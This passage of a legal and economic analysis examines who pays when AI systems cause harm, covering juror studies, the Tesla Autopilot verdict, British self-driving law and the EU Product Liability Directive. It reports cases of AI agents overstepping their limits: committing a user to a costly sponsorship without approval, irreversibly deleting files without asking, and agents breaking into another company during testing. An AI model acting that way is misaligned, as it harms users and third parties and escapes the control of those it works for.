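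The proposal could also make users pay for more than their share of the fault. If a start-up deployer went bankrupt after the 10, 55 and 35 division, the editor could owe $90,000 despite being only 35% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that small AI companies would face more liability, but argue that better incentives to prevent harm justify this. Exempting consumers with a small share of the fault would address the objection about users without weakening those incentives much.

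A rule borrowed from employment law would fit the main finding better. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two together, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A judge could similarly instruct jurors to treat an AI system's conduct as its deployer's. This would protect victims as well as users, because the AI's share could go only to the deployer. Participants in the experiment learned only that the AI could not bear fault, not who should answer for it. One concluded on their own that "its creator should bear the burden".

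### Who chose the means

Charging the deployer for everything its AI does would be unfair if the user told the AI to cause the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026) found in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that people take this into account. Their British and American participants read about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

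| What the user did | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| Gave no such instruction, and the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer that had skipped its security tests. The mock-juror study had no separate developer, since one company both built and ran the AI. Ratings of the user fell, even though he left the AI unsupervised in the new version of the story, and ratings of the AI barely changed. A separate developer in a real trial might therefore draw blame away from the user, though perhaps less if jurors can already blame a deployer.

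The way a lawyer describes the system could matter too. When the researchers presented the same AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user's blame for the hacking that the AI had chosen fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same.

How professionals work with AI also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged. Jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, than if he had read it twice.

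### Dividing fault by type of interaction

*Acting with AI* proposes basing the legal rule on such differences. It classifies the harmful step in a case by how the AI's actions relate to the person's plan.

| Interaction | How it works | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls each step | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings decide |
| Joint planning, with the AI choosing the means | The person sets a goal and the AI works out how to reach it | Mainly the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the harmful means |
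| Joint planning, with the person following advice | The AI recommends something and the person carries it out | Mainly the person if the AI disclosed its sources and uncertainty, but the developer may be liable if it did not |
| Autonomous drift | The AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it | The developer, under strict product liability |

A court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions. Did the person set an overall goal? Does a recorded chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the AI's stated abilities and permissions? Did the AI take a high-risk action, such as an irreversible one or one affecting third parties, without asking for confirmation?

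The paper applies these questions to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. This counts as joint planning, not drift, because the sponsorship was a means to his goal. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent commit to this without a spending cap or a request for approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it unlimited authority to pay.

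The data-loss story would come out similarly. The restaurant owner wanted a faster website, and the agent deleted files because the server was full. It did this irreversibly and without asking first, and the deployer could easily have made it ask. But the framework gives little guidance on the shop owner, who had ignored two emails recommending free backups. Mock jurors gave him 41% of the fault on average. A court would still have to weigh his carelessness under the ordinary rules. It would also have to turn the classification into percentages, and *Acting with AI* offers no formula for that.

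Jurors may also reject the distinction between joint planning and drift. Under the framework, the user bears no liability once the AI adopts its own goal, but Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user almost equally whether the AI had chosen only the means or also the goal. A judge would have to instruct jurors to clear a user whom many of them would otherwise blame.

A court would most need a complete, time-stamped log of the instructions, actions, permissions and approvals. The likely defendant, the developer or deployer, usually controls that log. *Acting with AI* would therefore let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete, and treat poor logging as evidence of a defective design. Its author has not yet tested the framework on a body of decided cases, and accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds would work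 better where the responsible party cannot pay.

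## Driver, car maker or insurer: the Tesla Autopilot verdict and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami faced the mock jurors' task in a real case. In *Benavides v. Tesla* it assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to George McGee, a driver who had stopped watching the road, and 33% to Tesla, which made the car and the software that was steering it. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

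### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019 McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over.

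Away from major highways, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard warned him that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the Tahoe was about 150 feet away. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

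McGee admitted he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him 11 seconds at his speed. He knew he was responsible for stopping at signs. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

### The case against Tesla

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the other, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The victims' experts pointed to three missing safeguards, and Tesla (2025) answered each in its post-trial motion.

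| Missing safeguard | The victims' evidence | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads | Tesla's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, and Cadillac already enforced such a limit | Of more than 70 models with driver assistance, only one Cadillac had the limit, and its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel |
| Better monitoring of the driver | Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and he could restore it by parking briefly | Only four cars used cameras to watch the driver, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
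| A warning or automatic braking | The car had detected the Tahoe | No car in 2019 would have stopped, and braking for objects outside the lane could cause other crashes |

The third complaint is the weakest, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and the victims didn't identify any car that would have stopped. The first is stronger. Autopilot already applied a lower speed limit on roads like this one, so the software could evidently tell them from highways. The main drawback of a restriction would have been that drivers lost Autopilot on other roads, where Tesla says it also makes driving safer.

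The lockouts are the best evidence that Tesla could foresee what McGee would do. Tesla recorded them but did not seriously restrict his use of the system. One expert proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three lockouts, which would not affect an attentive driver. Another thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee before the day of the crash.

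Tesla's marketing is better evidence of what ordinary buyers expected than of why McGee looked down. Tesla had claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and federal safety regulators later called the name "Autopilot" misleading. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. But nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase.

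### A promise to watch the road

Each time McGee switched on automatic steering, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla mainly argues that he accepted this responsibility and alone caused the crash by ignoring it. He was the least-cost avoider in the final seconds, when he only had to look up. Even the victims' expert agreed that he was then better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

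But Tesla could have acted months earlier, and for every driver with a similar record. Unlike the reader in *Walters v. OpenAI*, Benavides and Angulo could not heed the warnings, which appeared only on McGee's screen.

Causation was harder to prove. The victims' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide anyway, because under Florida law a defect need only be a substantial cause of the harm, and there was evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how foolproof a product has to be as an old question in product liability.

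### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury valued Angulo's loss at $70 million. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a law firm's summary, puts the award to Benavides's parents at $59 million. Tesla owed its 33% share of these sums and all of the punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

| | Angulo | Benavides's parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
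| Loss found by the jury | $70 million | $59 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $23.10 million | $19.47 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | | | $200 million |
| Tesla's bill | | | $242.57 million |

McGee's share of the loss was $86.43 million. He had settled with the victims before the trial and was not a defendant, so they could not collect the rest of his share from anyone. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed most of that sum too. McGee would have fared much worse against Tesla if he had been the one injured. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a driver with 67% of the fault recovers nothing in most states, and drivers are the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes.

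The punitive damages therefore make up more than four fifths of the total. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Without the punitive damages, refusing would have saved it money.

Florida allows punitive damages against a manufacturer only for conduct about as blameworthy as manslaughter, and Tesla says its conduct fell far short of that. It adds that a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages earlier in 2025 on a nearly identical record. Tesla also disputes the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's $42.57 million share of compensatory damages, Tesla would owe at most $127.71 million in punitive damages and $170.28 million in total. If it is based on the full $129 million, the $200 million punitive award is well within the limit.

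Economists usually defend punitive damages as a way to make up for cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability. Tesla's bill is 5.7 times its share of the loss. That would give it the right incentive if it paid in only about one in six of the cases in which it should. Many earlier Autopilot cases ended in dismissal or settlement, according to Fortune, but that does not show how many Tesla should have lost.

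In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has sided with Tesla, and that a state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

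Business groups have also asked the court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls large awards for obvious human error an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla is paying because it offered one safety feature without several others, so other manufacturers will offer none. Losing these features would be a serious loss if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. But manufacturers can instead restrict where a system works or suspend access for drivers who misuse it, which costs less than withdrawing it.

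### Britain: the insurer pays first

The Miami victims needed six years, two experts and a jury trial to establish Tesla's share. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 spares victims that dispute when a car was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it. A claim then has three stages:

1. The victim shows that the car caused the accident while driving itself. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective.
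2. The car's insurer pays for deaths, injuries and most property damage, though not for damage to the car itself. It pays less if the victim was partly at fault.
3. The insurer may recover the money from anyone else who is legally liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

The person in the driver's seat can claim too, unless the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. The insurer may also refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays injured strangers in such cases.

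Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must apply for authorisation and answer to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences such as speeding. If the car signals them to take over, it must give them enough time, and the immunity lasts until that time runs out. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insuring the car.

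The company's new responsibility is to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend its authorisation. Victims still claim from the insurer under the 2018 Act.

The 2018 Act's liability rules have been in force since April 2021, but the government had not listed any car as self-driving by the time Parliament passed the 2024 Act. Most of the 2024 Act needs further regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport announced that the full system of authorisation and immunity would start in the second half of 2027. The department planned to permit small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

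### The Miami crash under British rules

Neither Act's rules on self-driving would have covered McGee's car, because Autopilot needed a driver to monitor it. McGee would have been liable for careless driving, like any other motorist. But the victims would have had a better chance of full compensation than in Florida, because British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people, whereas Florida in 2019 did not generally require any such insurance. English law would also have let the victims collect all their compensation from McGee's insurer, which could then have claimed a contribution from Tesla.

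The last column of the table assumes that the car was authorised to drive itself on that road and that McGee had not touched the accelerator.

| | Miami | Britain, driver assistance | Britain, car driving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victims | McGee and Tesla, each for its own share | McGee's insurer, for the whole loss | The car's insurer, for the whole loss |
| What the victims must prove | McGee's carelessness, and a defect to reach Tesla | McGee's carelessness | That the car caused the crash while driving itself |
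| Who answers for missing the stop sign | McGee | McGee | The authorised company |
| How Tesla comes to pay | The victims sue it | The insurer or the victims claim from it | The insurer claims from it |

If McGee had pressed the accelerator in a self-driving car, the parties might have disputed whether he or the software was in control. The main advantage of a single policy covering both the driver and the software is that the same insurer would pay either way, so the dispute would matter little to the victims, even though it would matter a great deal to McGee and Tesla.

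The damages would be far smaller, however. The Miami jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million, while English law gives parents no bereavement award for an adult child, and English courts rarely award punitive damages. British victims are more certain to be paid, but a manufacturer stands to lose less money from each crash.

One part of the 2024 Act, aimed at ordinary driver assistance, makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. It also lets ministers reserve certain words for authorised vehicles, and the government consulted on those words in 2025. Once in force, these rules could affect a name like "Autopilot" even though the rest of the scheme would not apply to the car.

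An insurer that pays the victim first must then prove a defect or carelessness to get its money back. If insurers seldom succeed, car owners will fund most of the losses through their premiums. But higher premiums can also alert buyers to a danger they cannot see. If one model causes one extra £200,000 claim each year for every 1,000 cars on the road, insuring it should cost about £200 a year more, and buyers will notice that. Insurers also see many crashes, so they can detect a pattern that a single victim would miss.

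### When better software makes users less attentive

In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) examine how much of the loss the maker of such a system should bear. Their model of AI advice, discussed earlier, concerned users who trust a tool too much. In this one, the user's attention fades because the system seldom needs her. Each time she has to step in, the effort costs her 40, and she may do harm.

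| System | Chance she must step in | Average harm if she does | Development cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Basic | 60% | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| Advanced | 20% | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The advanced system is the best choice, although it makes each intervention more dangerous. The basic system raises the expected harm from 10 to 12 and is worthwhile only because it saves so much effort. The Miami victims described Autopilot similarly, except that the driver enjoyed the convenience while strangers bore the added risk.

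Three quarters of the users know that their attention will fade, and the rest do not. Suppose first that users bear all the liability. To sell to everyone, the maker can charge at most 14 for the basic system or 32 for the advanced one, which leaves a profit of 9 or 7. It therefore builds the basic system. (Obidzinski and Oytana use a price of 16 for the basic system, which is more than the informed users would pay, but the ranking is the same.)

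If the maker is liable for all the harm, it can charge everyone 16 for the basic system and expect to pay 12 in damages, or charge 32 for the advanced one and expect to pay 6. The basic system now loses 1 and the advanced one earns 1, so liability favours the better product. But informed users will pay 10 more than the others, because the maker has taken over a risk they knew about. If the maker sells the advanced system only to them, at 42, its profit rises from 1 to 2. Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that liability can improve a system and slow its spread.

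Their example compares only the two ways of selling the advanced system. With the same figures, the maker would do better still by selling the basic one to informed users for 26:

| Maker's choice when it is fully liable | Profit if 75% of users are informed | Profit if 40% are informed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system for everyone | −1 | −1 |
| Advanced system for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Basic system for informed users only | 5.5 | 0.6 |
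| Advanced system for informed users only | 2 | −10.6 |

When 75% of users are informed, full liability therefore leads the maker to sell the worse system and exclude a quarter of users, which raises the total cost from 41 to 44.5. When 40% are informed, the maker sells the advanced system to everyone, and the cost falls to 39. In this example, liability works best when most users do not understand their own limits, because they are then too large a share of the market for the maker to ignore.

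This partly supports the Chamber's warning about innovation, but the model assumes that a single maker builds a system worth having and pays a fixed share of every loss. Tesla was liable because the jury found its design or warnings inadequate, so a manufacturer in its position can reduce its liability by adding safeguards.

In a second version of the model, users can make an effort to stay alert, and all of them know their limits. The best rule is then to hold only the user liable, as in Obidzinski and Oytana's model of AI advice when users judge accuracy correctly. McGee fits this version poorly. He knew his duties but had been locked out 23 times, and few drivers could pay an $86 million share of a loss. Obidzinski and Oytana cite work by Hay and Spier (2005) on consumers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. That work supports making the manufacturer pay the shortfall, but under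 Florida's division of the loss, the victims bore it.

### When nobody is driving

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Steven Shavell (2020) considers a world where every car drives itself, so there is no driver to blame or keep attentive. He proposes strict liability, but with damages paid to the state instead of the victim.

The reason lies in collisions between two cars. Suppose cars A and B have a one in a thousand chance of colliding, and a collision would cost A's side $60,000 and B's side $40,000. The expected loss is $100. A $70 improvement to either car would prevent the collision, so one of the cars should have it.

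| Rule | What A's side expects to bear | What B's side expects to bear | Does either pay $70 for the improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each compensates the other | $40 | $60 | No |
| Each bears its own loss and pays the other's loss to the state | $100 | $100 | Yes |

Under ordinary strict liability, each side receives compensation for its own loss, so neither takes the whole cost of the accident into account. Payments to the state correct this and also give each side the right incentive to limit how much it uses the car.

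Under Shavell's rule, victims would have to rely on their own insurance, or on public support if they had none. Britain does the reverse, compensating the victim first and leaving the manufacturer's incentives to a later claim. Shavell's rule would also give both sides a reason to hide a minor collision, since each would owe the state money and neither would receive any. Self-driving cars could report their own crashes, but the state would need to make sure nobody had altered the records.

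The proposal would not have suited the Card Sound Road crash, because Benavides and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and a human driver was supposed to be watching the road. As long as people are expected to supervise driving software, courts and lawmakers still have to decide how much driver inattention a manufacturer should have planned for.

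## Makers pay without proof of fault: the European Union's Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, European Union law treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective AI system can owe damages for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive.

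The new directive bears on the dispute in *Benavides v. Tesla* about how much inattention a manufacturer should plan for. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat a machine user's lack of concentration as something a maker can foresee and state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A car maker in Tesla's position could not rely on its on-screen messages alone, though the victims would still have to prove that the car was defective.

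The directive's original text applied to products launched after 9 December, and the 1985 rules covered only those launched before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by making the directive apply to products launched after 8 December.

### What the directive covers

Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or on the developer's servers, and whether or not the user pays. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the software's defects.

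This helps the neighbour whose house caught fire because of the wrong battery. He could now claim that the shopping agent was the defective product.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work

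The directive removes the old €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). But the woman who bought the battery cannot use it to recover the $200 she wasted, because that is pure economic loss. Nor does the directive impose liability for discrimination or breaches of privacy. Victims of those harms depend on other laws, which the directive leaves in place.

### Judging a product that keeps changing

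A claimant must prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The court asks what the public at large may expect, taking into account how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what other products it will work with.

The court must also consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after launch. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This removes much of the foreseeability problem that *Acting with AI* describes in negligence law. A developer can't defend itself merely by showing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did.

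Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product by the safety people could expect when it went into circulation. The new directive extends that period until the maker no longer controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers may keep control for years, so a court can hold it to expectations that arose long after the launch. A better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

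The law treats a product as new after some updates. Unless product safety legislation sets another test, this happens when an update changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The same test applies to changes that result from continuous learning. When a product counts as new, the ten-year period after which claims expire restarts, and an AI system launched before December 2026 should come under the new rules.

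The directive does not specify how many errors an AI system may make before it counts as defective. Suppose a skin-cancer app misses 3% of melanomas and dermatologists miss 10%. A court might decide that the public cannot expect greater accuracy and reject a claim from a patient whose cancer the app missed, leaving the patient to bear the loss. If the court asked only whether the app had failed this patient, the maker would bear it. The first approach is closer to negligence, although the directive describes liability as "without fault", and the wording about public expectations seems to favour it.

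### When courts presume the missing proof

A victim of an AI error seldom has the test results or logs that would reveal a defect. If she sues and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the raw logs run to millions of lines.

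The directive then allows courts to presume some of what she cannot prove.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose the evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
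| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. A product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so a company cannot improve its position by failing to keep those records.

The last row will probably matter most for AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. Suppose her evidence makes it 65% likely that a defect caused her injury. She would normally lose in a court that demands near certainty, but the presumption would let her win unless the maker rebutted it. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, so national courts could set different thresholds.

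### The defences that remain

Makers of physical goods can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. Software makers mostly lose this defence, because they remain liable for defects caused by updates within their control and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe. A maker is not liable for a defect that resulted from obeying a legal requirement. A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions.

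The most contested defence, for development risks, lets a maker avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This will be hard to prove for familiar failures such as invented facts. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, regardless of expense, so a developer may not succeed by arguing that no test could cover every possible request.

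Countries may keep existing exceptions to this defence and add others for particular products. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) found in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a survey updated in August 2026, that nine countries had chosen to keep the defence in some form, while Finland's draft left it out. Under that draft, a Finnish victim could recover for a defect that nobody could have found. Li and colleagues would oppose this result because they see little deterrent value in liability for unforeseeable mistakes, although it would compensate the victim.

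A court may reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update. The maker owes no less if a third party contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product. The maker cannot limit its liability to the victim in its terms of service, and national law cannot cap that liability.

### From the manufacturer to the online platform

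The directive gives victims a long list of possible defendants, partly because many manufacturers have no office in the EU.

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | If its product is defective, including a product that another company made but that carries its name |
| Maker of a component, such as an AI model inside an app | If its component was defective and made the product defective |
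| Importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment company, which stores and dispatches goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative there |
| Company that substantially modifies a product | If it supplies the modified product and the original maker did not control the change |
| Distributor | If the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
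| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product |

The directive's list of liable parties does not include businesses that only use an AI system. If a hospital's diagnostic software injures a patient, her claim against the hospital depends on national law. A deployer counts as a manufacturer, however, if it puts its own name on the system or builds one for its own use.

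When more than one company is liable under the directive, each can be made to pay the full damages (joint and several liability), whereas Colorado's law generally limits each company to its own share. If a German company that sells a health app goes bankrupt, an injured user can collect her whole award from the American developer whose defective model the app runs on.

The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A small software firm can ask the manufacturer that uses its component to waive this right, but the victim can still claim against the small firm. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts omitted the waiver provision, and that Germany's government thought its existing contract law made it unnecessary.

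### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will miss the 9 December deadline for adopting them. An August survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), listed three countries that had finished adopting theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed a law in October that applies from 9 December.

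In August, eleven other countries had drafts, including Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. France was among seven at an earlier stage, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria has published a draft since then, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not sent a bill to parliament. In countries that adopt the rules late, victims will normally have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law permits.

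Countries must not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, but some draft laws may do so anyway. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. Denmark's draft would make distributors prove that they were not at fault. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether such differences are lawful.

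### Three errors under the new rules

Suppose a diabetic woman in Germany uses an app to calculate her insulin dose. It recommends ten units instead of one, and she collapses and spends a week in hospital. The directive covers her injury, and a tenfold overdose may count as an obvious malfunction, like the exploding glass bottle in the directive's recitals. Too much insulin typically causes low blood sugar, so the court could presume that the defect caused her injury. If the app had recommended six units instead of five, she would need the maker's records and perhaps an expert to prove her claim.

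The maker might argue that the dose was only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for an app whose purpose is to calculate doses from a patient's own measurements. A general chatbot that gives the same wrong dose is harder to classify, because it is software, like the app, but gives its advice in prose, as the newspaper did.

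In the second case, a father asks an AI agent to free space on his laptop, and it permanently deletes 12,000 family photographs. The directive covers the loss of private data, and the public can reasonably expect an agent to ask before it deletes family photographs. If a specialist can restore them for €900, the father can claim that sum. If a free backup exists, he may have no financial loss.

But his compensation could be smaller if the photographs are permanently lost than if they can be recovered. Old family pictures have hardly any market value, and he can claim for distress only if national law allows it. He also cannot claim for any pictures he used for work, even if he used them privately too. The shop whose records an agent deleted in the mock-juror experiment could not claim for them either.

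The third error is the one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a chatbot misstated a refund policy. Moffatt suffered no injury and lost no property or data, so he would have no claim under the directive. A European passenger in the same position would have to sue the airline under national contract or tort law.

### The directive that would have eased other claims

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the claims that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law. Companies as well as individuals could have claimed for any kind of harm that national law already recognised, such as discrimination in hiring.

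As Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, the proposal would have helped people who sued the providers or users of AI systems to obtain technical documents, and eased their burden of proof. It did not introduce strict liability, because a claimant would still have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. If the breach had probably influenced the output, the court would then have presumed a causal link between the two.

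A job applicant might be able to prove that a developer never tested its hiring tool for age bias and that a low score cost her the job. The presumption would have spared her the hardest step, which is proving that better testing would have changed her score. It would not have helped Moffatt, because his difficulty was not in tracing the chatbot's answer to a flaw in its development.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law, and technology companies had asked for simpler rules. The Parliament was divided, and its internal market committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15 in May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.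 The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* records.

### The dispute in October 2026

A year later, in a debate on 22 October, members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal to be brought back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that van Sparrentak wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

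Harm caused during testing is a better example of a gap in the law than the charger, because the Product Liability Directive already covers physical damage caused by defective software. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company cannot claim under the directive, and a developer has a defence if it never put the system on the market or into service. The victim of a test therefore has to rely on national law and probably has to prove fault.

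The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provides a full set of rules. In Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei points out that fines under that act punish a company without compensating its victims. He seems right, because although a regulator can prevent harm that a lawsuit would only compensate, that does not help someone the regulator failed to protect.

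Both sides also appeal to competitiveness. Kokalari argues that more regulation would hold back European developers while American and Chinese competitors move ahead. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative member who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, replies in CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* that companies already face 27 sets of national liability rules, which only large firms can afford to study. The withdrawn proposal would have removed only some of the differences between those rules, because each country would have kept its own definition of fault.

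Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission in the debate, blamed the member states' governments. He said the Commission had supported the proposal, but there was "a big reluctance" among the governments to take it forward. The speeches in Parliament did not change their reluctance.

### One operator for the victim to sue

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, concludes that neither directive deals adequately with high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. It recommends a more ambitious law that would impose strict liability for these systems and make a single operator responsible for answering victims' claims. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*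 attributes the study to the director of a European research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI.

The victim would claim from the operator, without having to work out whether the model, the app or the hospital's settings had caused her injury. The operator could then seek contributions from the other companies. Britain's rules for self-driving cars work similarly, except that an insurer pays first.

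The Product Liability Directive already lets a victim choose one defendant, because liability is joint and several. The proposal's main advantage is that she would not have to prove a defect. The patient whose melanoma the app missed could recover damages even if the app was more accurate than any doctor, so the operator would bear the residual cost.

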